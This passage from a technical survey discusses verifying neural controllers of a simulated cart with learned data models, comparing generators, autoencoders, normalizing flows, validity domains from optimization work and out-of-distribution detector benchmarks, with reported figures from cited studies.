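| No decoder in query, smallest version | 64 | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| No decoder in query, largest version | 1,300 | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

With the most realistic decoder, the solver could not prove any query, even though each covered only a line segment. It could still find violations, which again shows that a solver's ability to find violations is little indication of its ability to prove queries. Results were similar for a larger classifier with 72,000 ReLUs and 128 × 128 images. The solver proved 59 and 66 queries with the two smaller decoders and none with the largest, where 79 remained undecided.

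The approach without a decoder in the query splits the classifier into a first part that turns the image into features and a second part that turns the features into an answer. Hanspal and Lomuscio attach an invertible layer to the features and train it, together with a decoder, so that its outputs form a latent space. To verify a set of latent points, the solver runs the layer backwards to obtain features and passes those through the second part of the classifier. The solver never processes an image, so the query includes neither the decoder nor the first part of the classifier.

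The shorter query, however, proves a statement about sets of features instead of the images that a decoder produces, and some of these features may not correspond to any real image. To check this, Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded the counterexamples and ran the whole classifier on the results. Only 34% were still counterexamples for the photographs, compared with 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search around each failed counterexample raised these rates to between 92% and 100%, so there was usually a real violation nearby.

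In a loop, a detector could similarly read the first hidden layer of the dynamics model f instead of the raw triple (p, v, u). This might make verification less work, because the query would use those neurons for both prediction and detection. But f may discard differences between inputs that don't matter for its predictions on the training data. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same features, the detector can't distinguish them, and f makes the same prediction for both. This is a serious weakness because the plant may respond differently to the two.

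Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, addressed another difficulty with realistic generators, the sigmoid at every pixel. Their method first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines, and the solver searches for a violation. If the solver finds one that is inconsistent with the true sigmoid at some pixels, the method excludes it by adding bounds there, each with at most two straight pieces, and the solver searches again. Approximating every sigmoid more finely from the start gave worse results because it added detail that the proof didn't need.

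The generator takes an image and eight latent numbers and returns a changed version of the image, for instance sheared or in fog. The query is whether the classifier keeps its answer for all latent points within distance δ of the centre. On sheared digits, with the smallest pair of networks, bound propagation alone proved this up to an average δ of 0.104. A complete solver that kept the straight lines fixed reached 0.139, and the refinement method reached 0.157. At the largest δ each could prove, the solver with fixed lines took about 8 seconds and the refinement method about 84.

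Doubling the generator's hidden layer from 200 neurons to 400 lowered the refinement method's result from 0.157 to 0.118. Part of this drop may reflect a difference in units, because each generator scales its latent space differently.

The number of proofs also falls quickly as δ grows. For the largest digit networks, the method certified 76 of 100 sheared images at δ = 0.1, four at 0.2 and none at 0.5. Changes in brightness were much easier to verify, with 99, 96 and 89 images certified at the same three values. The published counts don't separate real violations from queries that ran out of time after 20 minutes.

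How the network under test was trained also made a large difference. At δ = 0.1, the method certified 62.4% of 500 sheared digits for an ordinary classifier and 86.6% for one whose training took the learned changes into account. Accuracy predicted certification poorly. Two other classifiers were about equally accurate on generated images (78.7% and 79.5%), but the method certified 37.0% for one and 73.8% for the other. In a loop, it may therefore help to take the accepted set into account when training the controller.

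### How much of the data a proof covers

Toledo and colleagues write that a radius of 5 in latent space amounts to verifying 99.99994% of the distribution. This is the probability that a single Gaussian variable lies within five standard deviations of its mean, and it doesn't apply to a ball in more than one dimension. In two dimensions, the probability of lying within a distance c of the centre is 1 − exp(−c²/2), and in general it follows from the chi-squared distribution. For a cube that extends from −c to c along every axis, the probability is the one-dimensional value raised to the power of the number of dimensions.

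| Latent dimensions | Share within a ball of radius 5 | Share within a cube from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.9996% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | About 1 part in 10¹⁵ | 99.994% |

In 100 dimensions the ball contains almost no codes, because a typical Gaussian point lies about 10 from the centre. DFV searches the cube because the tools don't support balls, so a proof would still cover nearly all codes. But the cube's corners are 50 from the centre, five times as far as a typical code, so the solver can again choose extreme points that training never reached.

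The experiment with verifiers used two latent dimensions and a radius of 3, and the resulting square contains 99.5% of the codes. In 512 dimensions, as in the decoders for DroNet, a cube of the same radius would contain about 25%.

Even covering 99.5% of the latent codes doesn't necessarily mean covering 99.5% of the clothing images. With two latent numbers, the decoder can produce only a two-dimensional family of images, and nearly every real photograph lies outside it. The share of test images within some tolerance of the decoder's outputs would be a more useful measure, but the study doesn't report it.

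The experiments by Wu and colleagues cover a tiny share of the latent codes. With eight latent dimensions, a box from −0.5 to 0.5 in each dimension holds less than 0.05% of a standard Gaussian distribution, and a ball of radius 0.5 holds even less. The largest distance in their tests across different kinds of change was 0.5. The certificates therefore apply to changes close to the generator's central version of each image, not to the full range of shears or fog it learned.

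Abu Zaid and colleagues are unusual in testing whether the flow's level sets match the data. Their first test compares the norms of real images' latent points with the norms expected under the flow's base distribution. For the digit zero, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0375, which isn't statistically significant, so a set intended to hold 99% of the data held at least 95.25% of the images in the test. The results for the other digits were similar, although not all passed.

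A second group of tests checks whether the latent points spread out in all directions, as the base distribution requires. Each coordinate should be positive as often as negative, but only about half of the 784 coordinates passed this test. The points also clearly failed a test of whether they are evenly distributed over all directions. So although the right share of the data lies within each radius, parts of the region inside that radius contain hardly any data. A detector that used this flow would have few false rejections but possibly many false acceptances.

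### From one input to ten steps

The cart's query is comparable to these in size. With an autoencoder at every step, it has 1,280 ReLUs, fewer than the pixel ramps in DFV's smallest decoder. But these experiments don't vary the number of steps or repeat a data model within one query, so they don't show how solving time grows with the horizon. When Abu Zaid and colleagues varied depth and region size separately, region size affected Marabou far more than depth did. This could be a problem for loops, where the range of possible states can widen at every step.

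ERAN needed only 20 milliseconds for its proofs because the limits applied to the latent input. In a closed loop, a generator can provide this advantage only for the starting state. Testing INVPROP-style methods on a loop where a detector is applied repeatedly would therefore be more informative than getting faster results with generators.

The improvement in counterexamples is more likely to carry over. A good detector at every step should keep the solver from using very unfamiliar inputs to produce a violation. But if solvers again favour extreme points, many of the trajectories they return will run close to the threshold, where f has the least data to support it. An engineer can see whether a picture of a boot is plausible, but checking a list of positions, velocities and forces means comparing each triple with the nearest recorded ones or repeating the run on the plant.

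Small errors in coverage matter more in a closed loop than for a single image. Suppose a level set intended to hold 99% of the data holds only 95.25%, the lowest share consistent with the gap measured for the digit zero. For a single image, the proof omits 4.75% of cases instead of 1%. Over ten steps with independent rejections, it would omit about 38% of trajectories instead of 10%. Adjusting the radius on held-out data, as Abu Zaid and colleagues recommend, can correct the coverage error for data that resemble the log.

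The learned data model can't correct for a change of controller. If a cautious driver who always braked at p = 0.5 recorded the cart's log, and the neural controller brakes at p = 0.8, the controller will regularly produce triples that are rare or absent in the log. A detector that accepts 99% of the driver's triples might then reject most of the controller's runs before the cart gets near the barrier.

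## Optimization studies that keep learned models within their data

Process engineers and operations researchers often fit a model to data and then use an optimizer to find the inputs with the best predicted result. The optimizer tends to pick inputs for which the model's prediction is too favourable. In an example from Zhu and Burer's *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2025), an optimizer set avocado prices in eight US regions using a demand model trained on past sales. It set seven of the eight prices at the permitted maximum of $2.00, far from most of the recorded prices, which averaged $1.14. The usual remedy is a validity domain, a constraint that keeps the inputs near the training data. It has the same role as a detector's accepted set. Courrieu proposed a validity domain for neural networks in 1994.

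Verification can take the same form. A solver can maximize the cart's position at step k over all accepted trajectories and check whether the maximum exceeds 1. The maximum tends to fall where f overestimates the next position, which can cause false violations, rather than where f underestimates it, which can hide real crashes. Optimization studies usually measure the model's error at the point the optimizer returns, so they show how well a validity domain prevents false violations but provide little evidence about false proofs.

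An optimizer needs only one good point, whereas a proof has to cover every familiar trajectory. If the domain excludes half of the good points, the optimizer's user may lose a little performance, and can still try the chosen point on the real process. In verification, anything the domain wrongly excludes is a gap in the proof. An optimizer can also stop early with a nearly optimal solution, but a verifier has to rule out violations everywhere it hasn't yet searched.

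### A convex hull or a learned boundary

Schweidtmann and colleagues choose between two validity domains by examining the shape of the data. Their method, persistent homology, connects all recorded points that lie within a distance ε of each other. As ε increases, clusters merge and holes fill in. Clusters and holes that persist over a wide range of ε probably belong to the data's overall shape. If the method finds any, they train a one-class support vector machine. Otherwise they use the convex hull.

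They tested both domains on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each data set, they trained a small network to imitate a known function with several peaks and valleys, minimized the network's output within each domain, and compared its prediction at the minimizing point with the function's true value there.

| Data set | Clusters or holes | Error, hull | Error, support vector machine | Time, hull | Time, support vector machine |
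|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | None | 8.52 | 0.11 | 0.09 s | 0.19 s |
| Two circles | Clusters | 3.65 | 0.01 | 0.09 s | 0.25 s |
| Box | None | 2.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 s | 0.24 s |
| Box with hole | Hole | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.08 s | 0.36 s |
| Circle with hole | Hole | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 s | 0.75 s |
| Two ovals | Clusters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 s | 0.22 s |
| Oval | None | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 s | 0.20 s |
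| Second box | None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 s | 0.31 s |

On the banana-shaped data, the hull let the optimizer choose a point outside the banana, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3. The topological analysis would not have prevented this, because a banana has no holes and forms a single cluster, so the procedure recommends the hull. It also recommends the hull for the first box, where a few noisy outliers stretch the hull into sparsely covered areas. The support vector machine can leave such outliers outside its boundary. Two of the three largest errors therefore occur where the team's procedure would choose the hull. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can show that a hull is insufficient but cannot confirm that it is sufficient.

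The times in the table are for the reduced-space version, in which the solver splits only the ranges of the original inputs. In the full-space version with the support vector machine, the same solver took from 140 seconds to the 1,000-second limit. The short reduced-space times don't carry over to a mixed-integer query for the cart, because the networks used smooth tanh functions instead of ReLUs. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, point out that encoding ReLUs with binary variables rules out a reduced-space formulation, since the solver has to control those variables.

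The team also applied the method to a sulfur recovery unit, using about 10,000 industrial measurements. The two networks that predict the gas concentrations have 20 inputs: five gas and air flows, each at four points in time. The analysis found holes and a separate cluster in the data, so the team used a support vector machine. The solver took 0.33 seconds to set the only free input, the current secondary air flow. The predicted gas mixture was almost exactly on target, but without a physical model of the unit, the team couldn't check that prediction or study the closed loop. They also warn that long horizons may require far more computation.

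### Six methods compared

The isolation-forest constraints described earlier come from *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Optimization over Pre-Trained Predictive Models* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as *Careful! Training Relevance is Real* (2022). The paper compares six validity domains: the isolation forest, the one-class support vector machine, the convex hull, the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest recorded points, and a domain based on principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The 210 test instances combined 70 data sets with three kinds of predictive model. The isolation forest brought the largest improvements, followed by the support vector machine, while those from the convex hull were much smaller. Some runs with the support vector machine reached the one-hour limit.

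Some shortcuts in this comparison would be unsafe in a proof. For instance, the nearest-neighbour constraint used only the top 10% of the data. That suits an optimizer, which searches for points at least as good as the best recorded ones, but the same constraint in the cart's query would exclude familiar states near the other 90%.

Zhu and Burer repeated the test procedure on a larger scale with four domains: a box bounded by the smallest and largest recorded values of each input, the convex hull, the isolation forest, and a new domain of their own. They ran 37,800 experiments on seven benchmark functions with two to ten inputs, varying the model, noise, sample size and sampling method. Their results are less favourable to the isolation forest. Across the 14 combinations of function and sampling method, the forest's median prediction error was lower than the hull's in only five and higher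 than the box's in four.

The forest's chosen point was closer to the true optimum than the hull's in 13 of the 14 cases, which may help explain why the forest performed well as an optimization tool. But a proof has no optimum to approach, so prediction error is the more relevant measure, and the forest has no clear advantage over simpler domains on that measure.

The forest's computation time also varied widely. Shi and colleagues found it efficient, but when Zhu and Burer tried it on a problem with five or ten inputs and a learned constraint, each experiment took hours instead of seconds. They left it out of that test and another with 20 inputs.

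### Constraining the prediction as well

The extended domain is a convex hull that includes the model's output as well as its input. For the cart, a recorded transition consists of five numbers: p, v, u, and the next position and velocity. The three inputs and f's two predictions must together lie in the convex hull of the recorded transitions. The extended domain can therefore exclude a familiar input if the prediction for it doesn't fit the data.

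Zhu and Burer illustrate this with the function (x − 1.75)², recorded at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. A straight line fitted to these four points is 0.5x − 0.406. Minimizing it over the ordinary hull gives x = 1, where the line predicts 0.09 and the true value is 0.56. The extended hull also requires the point on the line to lie within the quadrilateral formed by the four recorded points, which moves the minimum to x = 1.375. There the line predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14, so the error falls from 0.47 to 0.14.

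In the large comparison, the extended hull had the lowest median prediction error in 13 of the 14 cases. With 20 inputs, its median error was 1% of the box's, compared with 9% for the ordinary hull.

In a proof, however, the extended hull can exclude correct predictions. If a perfect model replaced the straight line in the example, its curve would lie below the straight lines between neighbouring recorded points, and so outside the quadrilateral everywhere except at the four recorded points. This would not happen if the cart's dynamics were exactly linear, because averaging recorded inputs would average the next states in the same way. For curved dynamics, the hull can be enlarged by a margin, but this gives up some of the benefit. On one benchmark function, a margin of 5% of the domain's diameter raised the median error from 0.09 to 0.83 times the median error with the box.

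A worse problem arises at the end of a trajectory. If the cart's log contains no position beyond 1, the extended hull excludes every predicted crash, so the solver would prove any controller safe. The same would happen if the detector had to accept the unsafe state itself. To avoid this, the query for step k would have to constrain only the inputs for the last transition, from x(k − 1) to x(k).

Zhu and Burer's pricing tests show that a domain that makes predictions more accurate can also exclude better prices. In a problem with two products and a cap on total demand, the extended hull's median prediction error was 0.16 times the box's, but its chosen prices were about 17 times as far from the true optimum. In the avocado example, the predicted profit fell from $45.84 million without a domain to $38.02 million with the ordinary hull and $32.54 million with the extended one. The last figure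 may be the most realistic, but nobody knows the true demand at those prices.

### A likelihood inside a mixed-integer program

Work on counterfactual explanations is closer to verification. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that changes a classifier's decision, such as a shorter loan period that would have led a bank to approve an application. A verifier looks for the same kind of change when it tests a classifier's robustness, and in both cases a change that makes the input unrealistic is of little use.

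*Don't Explain Noise* (2022) uses an isolation forest of 50 trees to keep the search realistic. Its constraints use the average depth over all trees, which avoids the mismatch between query and monitor that Shi and colleagues' stricter rule can cause.

*Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) instead encodes a likelihood. A sum-product network builds a complicated distribution from simple ones. Its leaves are distributions of single variables, such as a histogram of the cart's velocity. Product nodes multiply distributions of different variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages. For the cart, a small network might average five components, each the product of one histogram for p, one for v and one for u.

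The encoding works with logarithms, which turn products into sums. A sum node is harder, because the logarithm of a sum isn't linear. Němeček and colleagues replace it with its largest term. If z₁, …, zₙ are the logarithms of the n weighted terms, then

max zᵢ ≤ log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) ≤ max zᵢ + log n.

A solver can represent the maximum with one binary variable for each term. In the team's experiments, the resulting log-likelihood was too low by an average of at most 0.53 on each data set.

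Underestimating the density is harmless in a search for a plausible counterfactual, because every point admitted is at least as likely as required. In a proof, however, it would leave out some accepted states. The verifier should instead use the upper bound, which adds log n at every sum node. With a single sum node over five components, the query would then admit every point above the density threshold, plus some with densities as low as a fifth of the threshold. Networks with several layers of sum nodes could require a larger margin. The histogram encoding also needs a small fix, because the published version leaves a thin gap at the upper edge of each bin, similar to the one in the isolation-forest encoding.

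Němeček and colleagues measured computing time on three data sets about people's finances, using a classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. They tried likelihood thresholds at the lower quartile and the median of the training data. They gave the solver up to 120 seconds per search, and the times below also include setting up the problem.

| Data set | Inputs | Median time, no likelihood | Lower-quartile threshold | Median threshold | Solutions found at median threshold |
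|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10, all numerical | 0.80 s | 19.27 s | 122.50 s | 60.0% |
| Adult | 9, mostly categories | 1.52 s | 10.64 s | 17.70 s | 90.6% |
| German Credit | 20, mostly categories | 1.56 s | 2.71 s | 2.93 s | 99.4% |

The data set with only numerical inputs had by far the longest search times, which is discouraging for plant states because they are also numerical. Its success rate was lower at the median threshold because some searches reached the time limit. A detector would normally accept about 99% of the data, so its threshold would be lower than both thresholds tested, which probably helps. But a proof must show that no solution exists, whereas these searches usually have one to find.

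The constraint made the answers more plausible. On the 254 Give Me Some Credit cases where every compared method found an answer, it raised the average log-likelihood from −27.1 to −18.3. The answers were also almost twice as far from the original input. In a closed loop, the corresponding counterexamples would be more typical trajectories, but the solver might need much longer to find them.

The encoding needs one binary variable for each histogram bin and one for each term of a sum node. With ten bins per histogram, the cart's five-component network would need 155 binary variables per step, or 1,550 over ten steps, while the loop has only 960 ReLUs. Němeček and colleagues chose sum-product networks partly because flows usually contain smooth nonlinear functions that are hard to encode. Flows built from additive couplings avoid those functions, and the one in the earlier example adds only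 640 ReLUs over ten steps.

### What changes with only a few inputs

Some difficulties in these studies come from high dimensions and matter less for a cart. With 100 or more inputs, the convex hull of the recorded points excludes almost every new point, even one from the same source. For a cart with three inputs and 10,000 recorded triples, the hull would exclude few such points, and an engineer can also plot the data and look for holes.

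But the banana-shaped data had only two inputs, and the hull still allowed the largest error in the test. A controller can easily produce data of this shape. Suppose a driver lets the cart coast until p = 0.5 and then brakes harder as it approaches the barrier, reaching u = −0.5 at p = 1. Leaving velocity aside, the log contains the pairs (0, 0) and (1, −0.5), so the hull also contains their midpoint, (0.5, −0.25), even though the driver never braked at that position. A neural controller that brakes earlier could produce this pair, and it would lie inside the hull.

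Two convex pieces, one for coasting and one for braking, would fit this log much better. Schweidtmann and colleagues mention such unions of flat-sided shapes as an existing extension of the hull, but warn that they become impractical with very many points or dimensions. For the cart, this union would need at most two binary variables per step, or 20 over ten steps, compared with 320 additional ReLUs for the autoencoder. The monitor could check the same union, so the query would match the monitor exactly. Someone would still have to choose the pieces and leave enough margin around them for ordinary variation in the driver's inputs.

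## Detection benchmarks and the reliability of the accepted set

Researchers usually test a detector on samples of normal and abnormal points and report the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal point scores higher than a random normal one. A solver can use any point that the detector accepts, not just sampled ones, so a small region of false acceptances can determine whether a proof succeeds while hardly affecting the AUROC.

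The autoencoder from the earlier example scores a triple (p, v, u) by |p + u|/2, because the driver chose u close to −p. Suppose p + u is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 in the log, and a benchmark draws abnormal points evenly from a cube in which p, v and u each run from −10 to 10. For a small number t, the chance that an abnormal point has |p + u| below t is about t/10. Normal points have an average |p + u| of 0.1, so a random abnormal point scores lower than a random normal one about 1% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. If the threshold rejects the highest-scoring 1% of the log, the detector accepts about 2% of the abnormal points.

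The same detector may accept every pair that the closed loop can produce. If the neural controller has learned the driver's rule exactly, it outputs u = −p in every state, so the score is 0 whether the cart moves at v = 0.5 or v = 10. All these pairs lie in the 2% of the cube that the detector accepts. If f is wrong at high speeds, the detector does not keep the solver away from them.

A larger test sample may not reveal such a region. If the region fills a millionth of the space from which a benchmark draws 10,000 abnormal points, there is a 99% chance that none of the points lands in it.

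### Points that autoencoders copy too well

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder always has regions far from the data where its reconstruction error is zero. A fully trained linear autoencoder projects its input onto the line or plane spanned by the few directions in which the data vary most, and outputs that projection. A point already in that line or plane is its own projection, so the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, however far it lies from every recorded point.

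An autoencoder with a single ReLU can still copy inputs far from the data exactly. Suppose every recorded point has the form (α, α), with α between 0 and 1. An autoencoder can compute the code z = max((a + b)/2 + 1, 0) for an input (a, b) and return (z − 1, z − 1). It correctly copies (0.3, 0.3) exactly, but it also copies (100, 100) exactly, with code 101, although the nearest recorded point is 140 units away. The ReLU does help in the negative direction. The code for (−5, −5) is 0, so the copy is (−1, −1), and each component is off by 4.

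Bouman and Heskes argue that larger ReLU networks have the same weakness, because the neurons may stop switching on or off beyond the edge of the data. The network is then a single affine function there, as in the linear case. They trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data sets and mapped the reconstruction error over the plane. With 100 points from one Gaussian, a ReLU network reconstructed points almost perfectly in an area well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Such areas were larger with banana-shaped data. With two separate clusters, the network also accurately reconstructed some points in the gap between them.

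Sigmoid networks did better, since a sigmoid levels off at both ends. On the single Gaussian, the low-error region ended where the data ended. With two clusters, a band between them still had lower error than many normal points. But with sigmoids, the cart's query could no longer be written in linear arithmetic, which would make the detector harder to verify.

The other experiments used handwritten digits and a two-number code. After training a network on the digits 4, 5 and 7, the team decoded a point in code space and got a shape that resembled none of them. The network reconstructed this shape with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image, so any error threshold that accepts even one training image also accepts the shape. A network trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61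 for real images. Another low-error area was harmless because it contained slanted 1s of a rare but real kind.

These failures occurred only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random seed. In some runs, a region whose points the network copied well vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. An engineer therefore can't infer from one successful autoencoder that the next will be safe. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each trained network for abnormal points that it copies well, either by scanning the code space or by gradient descent.

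The two-dimensional experiments are relevant to a cart, even if the image experiments may seem remote from one. The failure requires only a ReLU network and a direction in which the data end, so a detector with three inputs is just as susceptible to it.

### Two remedies for autoencoders

Checking the code as well as the reconstruction error removes the false acceptances farthest from the training data. Zhou multiplies the estimated probability that the code lies among the training codes by a second estimate that falls as the reconstruction error grows. One version of this method had a false-positive rate of 0.2% at a true-positive rate of 95% on features from an image classifier.

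The cruder limit suggested earlier keeps each code variable within its recorded range, so the decoder can produce only a bounded set of copies. An accepted input must lie within the threshold of one of these copies, which means the accepted set is bounded too. In the diagonal example, the recorded codes run from 1 to 2, so the detector rejects (100, 100), whose code is 101.

Gaps in the data are harder to exclude. If two clusters have codes near 0 and 1, the code range also contains 0.5, which may decode to a point halfway between them. The mixture of 0 and 1 was probably such a case. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances or densities in code space can reliably fix this, since abnormal points can have codes close to normal ones. Using a union of two code ranges would exclude a clear gap, adding one binary variable per step, but only if someone has noticed the gap.

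The other remedy changes the training. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, observe that ordinary training lowers the error on recorded points but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. Their autoencoder, trained on handwritten digits, also copied blank images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets, but it failed to copy a picture of a shirt.

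They turn the reconstruction error l(w) into a density,

p(w) = exp(−l(w)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is the integral of the numerator over all inputs, so that the total probability is 1. Maximizing the likelihood of the data then means minimizing the average of l(w)/T plus log Ω. A low error in an unfamiliar region increases Ω and so worsens the result. For the autoencoder that copies an entire infinite line, Ω would be infinite.

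Nobody can compute Ω directly for a large network, so each training step draws points from the current density, raises the error there and lowers it on recorded points. The result depends on where this sampling starts. A common shortcut starts short random walks from recorded points. These walks never reach distant regions that the network also copies well, so the error there stays low. In a test with eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring in two dimensions, this shortcut left a false peak in the middle. Yoon and colleagues start the walks from decoder outputs, which the network tends to copy well, and this gave an accurate density in the same test.

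The method doesn't change the autoencoder's architecture, so the verification query doesn't grow. But training corrects only the regions that the sampling finds. An engineer could use a solver to find false acceptances, add them to the samples, and train again.

### Flows on images and flows on states

Flows have normalization built in, but they can still assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, a flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers (SVHN) than to test photographs from CIFAR-10. The test photographs scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A flow trained on clothing likewise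 assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.83 bits) than to clothing (2.96 bits). However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

One of their experiments tested the kind of flow that suits a verification query. At first the varying determinant seemed to explain why unfamiliar images of house numbers received higher densities than the training data, because it was much larger for the house numbers. The team then restricted the coupling layers to additions, which makes the determinant constant, as in VeriFlow, but the problem remained. They trace it partly to the variances of the two data sets. Unfamiliar data that sit close to the middle of the training data and vary less can have a higher density than typical training points.

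Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found an AUROC of only 0.06 for a flow with affine couplings separating the photographs from house numbers. Their explanation is specific to images. Each coupling layer can raise the likelihood by predicting some pixels from the others, and neighbouring pixels in any picture usually have similar colours. The flow learns this rule, which works even better on simple pictures than on the training data. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that flows without coupling layers also assign higher likelihoods to house numbers.

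A state such as (p, v, u) has no neighbouring pixels, so this mechanism should matter much less for the cart. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced pixels with 1,792 features from an image classifier, the AUROC rose above 0.99 in five of six comparisons and was 0.73 in the sixth, the original pair. They also tested two tables of measurements from particle physics, training a flow on one class of events and treating the other as abnormal.

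| Data | Inputs | AUROC, trained on background | AUROC, trained on signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPMASS | 15 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The flows now ranked the classes in the right order, but the scores overlapped considerably. Some of the overlap may be unavoidable, because different events can produce similar measurements.

De Bruin's master's thesis, *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (2024), removes that uncertainty by using data with a known density. De Bruin trained plain flows on correlated Gaussians and compared their likelihoods with the true ones on nearly 300 test distributions. When the test data had the same centre but a different spread, the flow's estimates stayed close to the truth. When the centre moved, the flow overestimated the likelihood, and the error grew with the distance. With 20 inputs, a shift of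 0.25 combined with a slightly smaller spread made the flow's likelihoods for the test data coincide with those for the training data, so no threshold could separate the two. The overestimate was less noticeable in higher dimensions, so using a small number of inputs may not solve the problem.

Theory also gives a reason for caution in any dimension, because training evaluates the density only at recorded points. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar points, another density matches the first at every recorded point and takes arbitrarily high values at the unfamiliar ones. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the recorded points and moves the rest of the probability to the unfamiliar ones.

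Held-out data would reveal that extreme construction, but not a milder one. Suppose the cart's three inputs, after scaling, follow a standard Gaussian. The set that holds 99% of the data is a ball with a volume of about 160, and the density at its edge, 0.00022, is the threshold for acceptance. If the model moves 0.1% of its probability to a distant region, it can raise a volume of about 4.6 there above the threshold. The average log-likelihood on held-out data, which is the usual test of a density model, then falls by 0.001. With 10,000 held-out points, that change is undetectable because the random error in the average is about 0.012.

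Normalization limits the damage, because the total probability is 1 and so the region where a density exceeds t can't have a volume of more than 1/t, or about 4,600 in this example. An ordinary autoencoder has no such limit, and the one that copies an infinite line accepts an infinite volume. For a flow with a constant determinant κ, an engineer can calculate the accepted volume exactly by dividing the volume of the accepted latent set by κ. If the result is much larger than the volume the log appears to fill, something is wrong. The calculation doesn't show where the excess lies, and an extra region of volume 4.6 would be easy to miss next to a ball of volume 160.

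### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density estimate may not identify the right states. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) bases its argument on the change-of-variables formula that flows use. A change of coordinates that stretches space unevenly can alter which points have the lowest density.

Suppose the cart's recorded speeds v are uniform between 0 and 1, and the detector rejects the 1% of the data with the lowest density. Its input could be v², the logarithm of v, or v itself, all of which hold the same information. If the input is v² (proportional to kinetic energy), the density is 1/(2v), which is lowest for the fastest runs, so the detector rejects speeds above 0.99. If the input is the logarithm of v, the density is v, and the detector rejects speeds below 0.01. If the input is v, the density is constant, so there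 is no basis for rejecting one speed rather than another.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching a single coordinate can produce almost any ranking of the points by density. They also prove that with two or more inputs, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without altering the overall distribution. Requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian, as the latent points of a flow do, therefore doesn't help. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a physics example in which new coordinates move the signal to where the background is dense, so a search for low densities fails.

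Points that could never occur are an exception to this dependence on coordinates. For a cart with a top speed of 1, a speed of 10 is abnormal whether one records v, v² or log v. Yoon and colleagues note that a point with zero density in one set of coordinates has zero density in any other, and they argue that most test cases in the field are of this kind. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. The coordinates matter most for states that are possible but rare, such as the fastest approaches to the barrier. An engineer should at least make sure that the choice of coordinates doesn't cause the detector to reject these states by accident.

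One remedy is to compare the density of the data with that of a background chosen to represent abnormal points. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, and choosing a uniform one amounts to choosing coordinates again. The ratio would also be harder to encode. With two flows that have constant determinants and Laplace base distributions, a point is accepted if the sum norm of its latent point under the data flow exceeds that under the background flow by no more than a fixed amount. The background norm needs a case split for each component, which means three binary variables per step for the cart.

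### A benchmark on trajectories

Most detection benchmarks use images or single rows of a table as inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses trajectories of a simulated lunar lander flown by a trained neural controller. The lander has eight state variables and four possible engine commands. The paper fits eight detectors to 30 normal trajectories of up to 500 steps and tests them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 trajectories for each kind. Each fault begins at step 166, and the paper compares scores after that point with scores from fault-free runs at the same time steps.

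The table gives averages over the nine faults. The third column is the share of normal steps that a detector rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. The last column uses each detector's own threshold. If a detector raises no alarm, the maximum of 334 steps is recorded.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps rejected | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a probabilistic dynamics model | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
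| Statistics over a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among several dynamics models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence from similar recorded trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Running sum of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The detector with the highest AUROC can't serve as the condition in a proof because it compares the observed next state with predictions from a learned model, and a verification query has only the next state that f predicts. It could still run as a second monitor on the plant. The disagreement score needs only the current state and control input. Adding four dynamics models of the same size as f would increase the cart's ten-step query from 960 ReLUs to 3,520. A limit on the variance of their predictions is a convex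 quadratic constraint.

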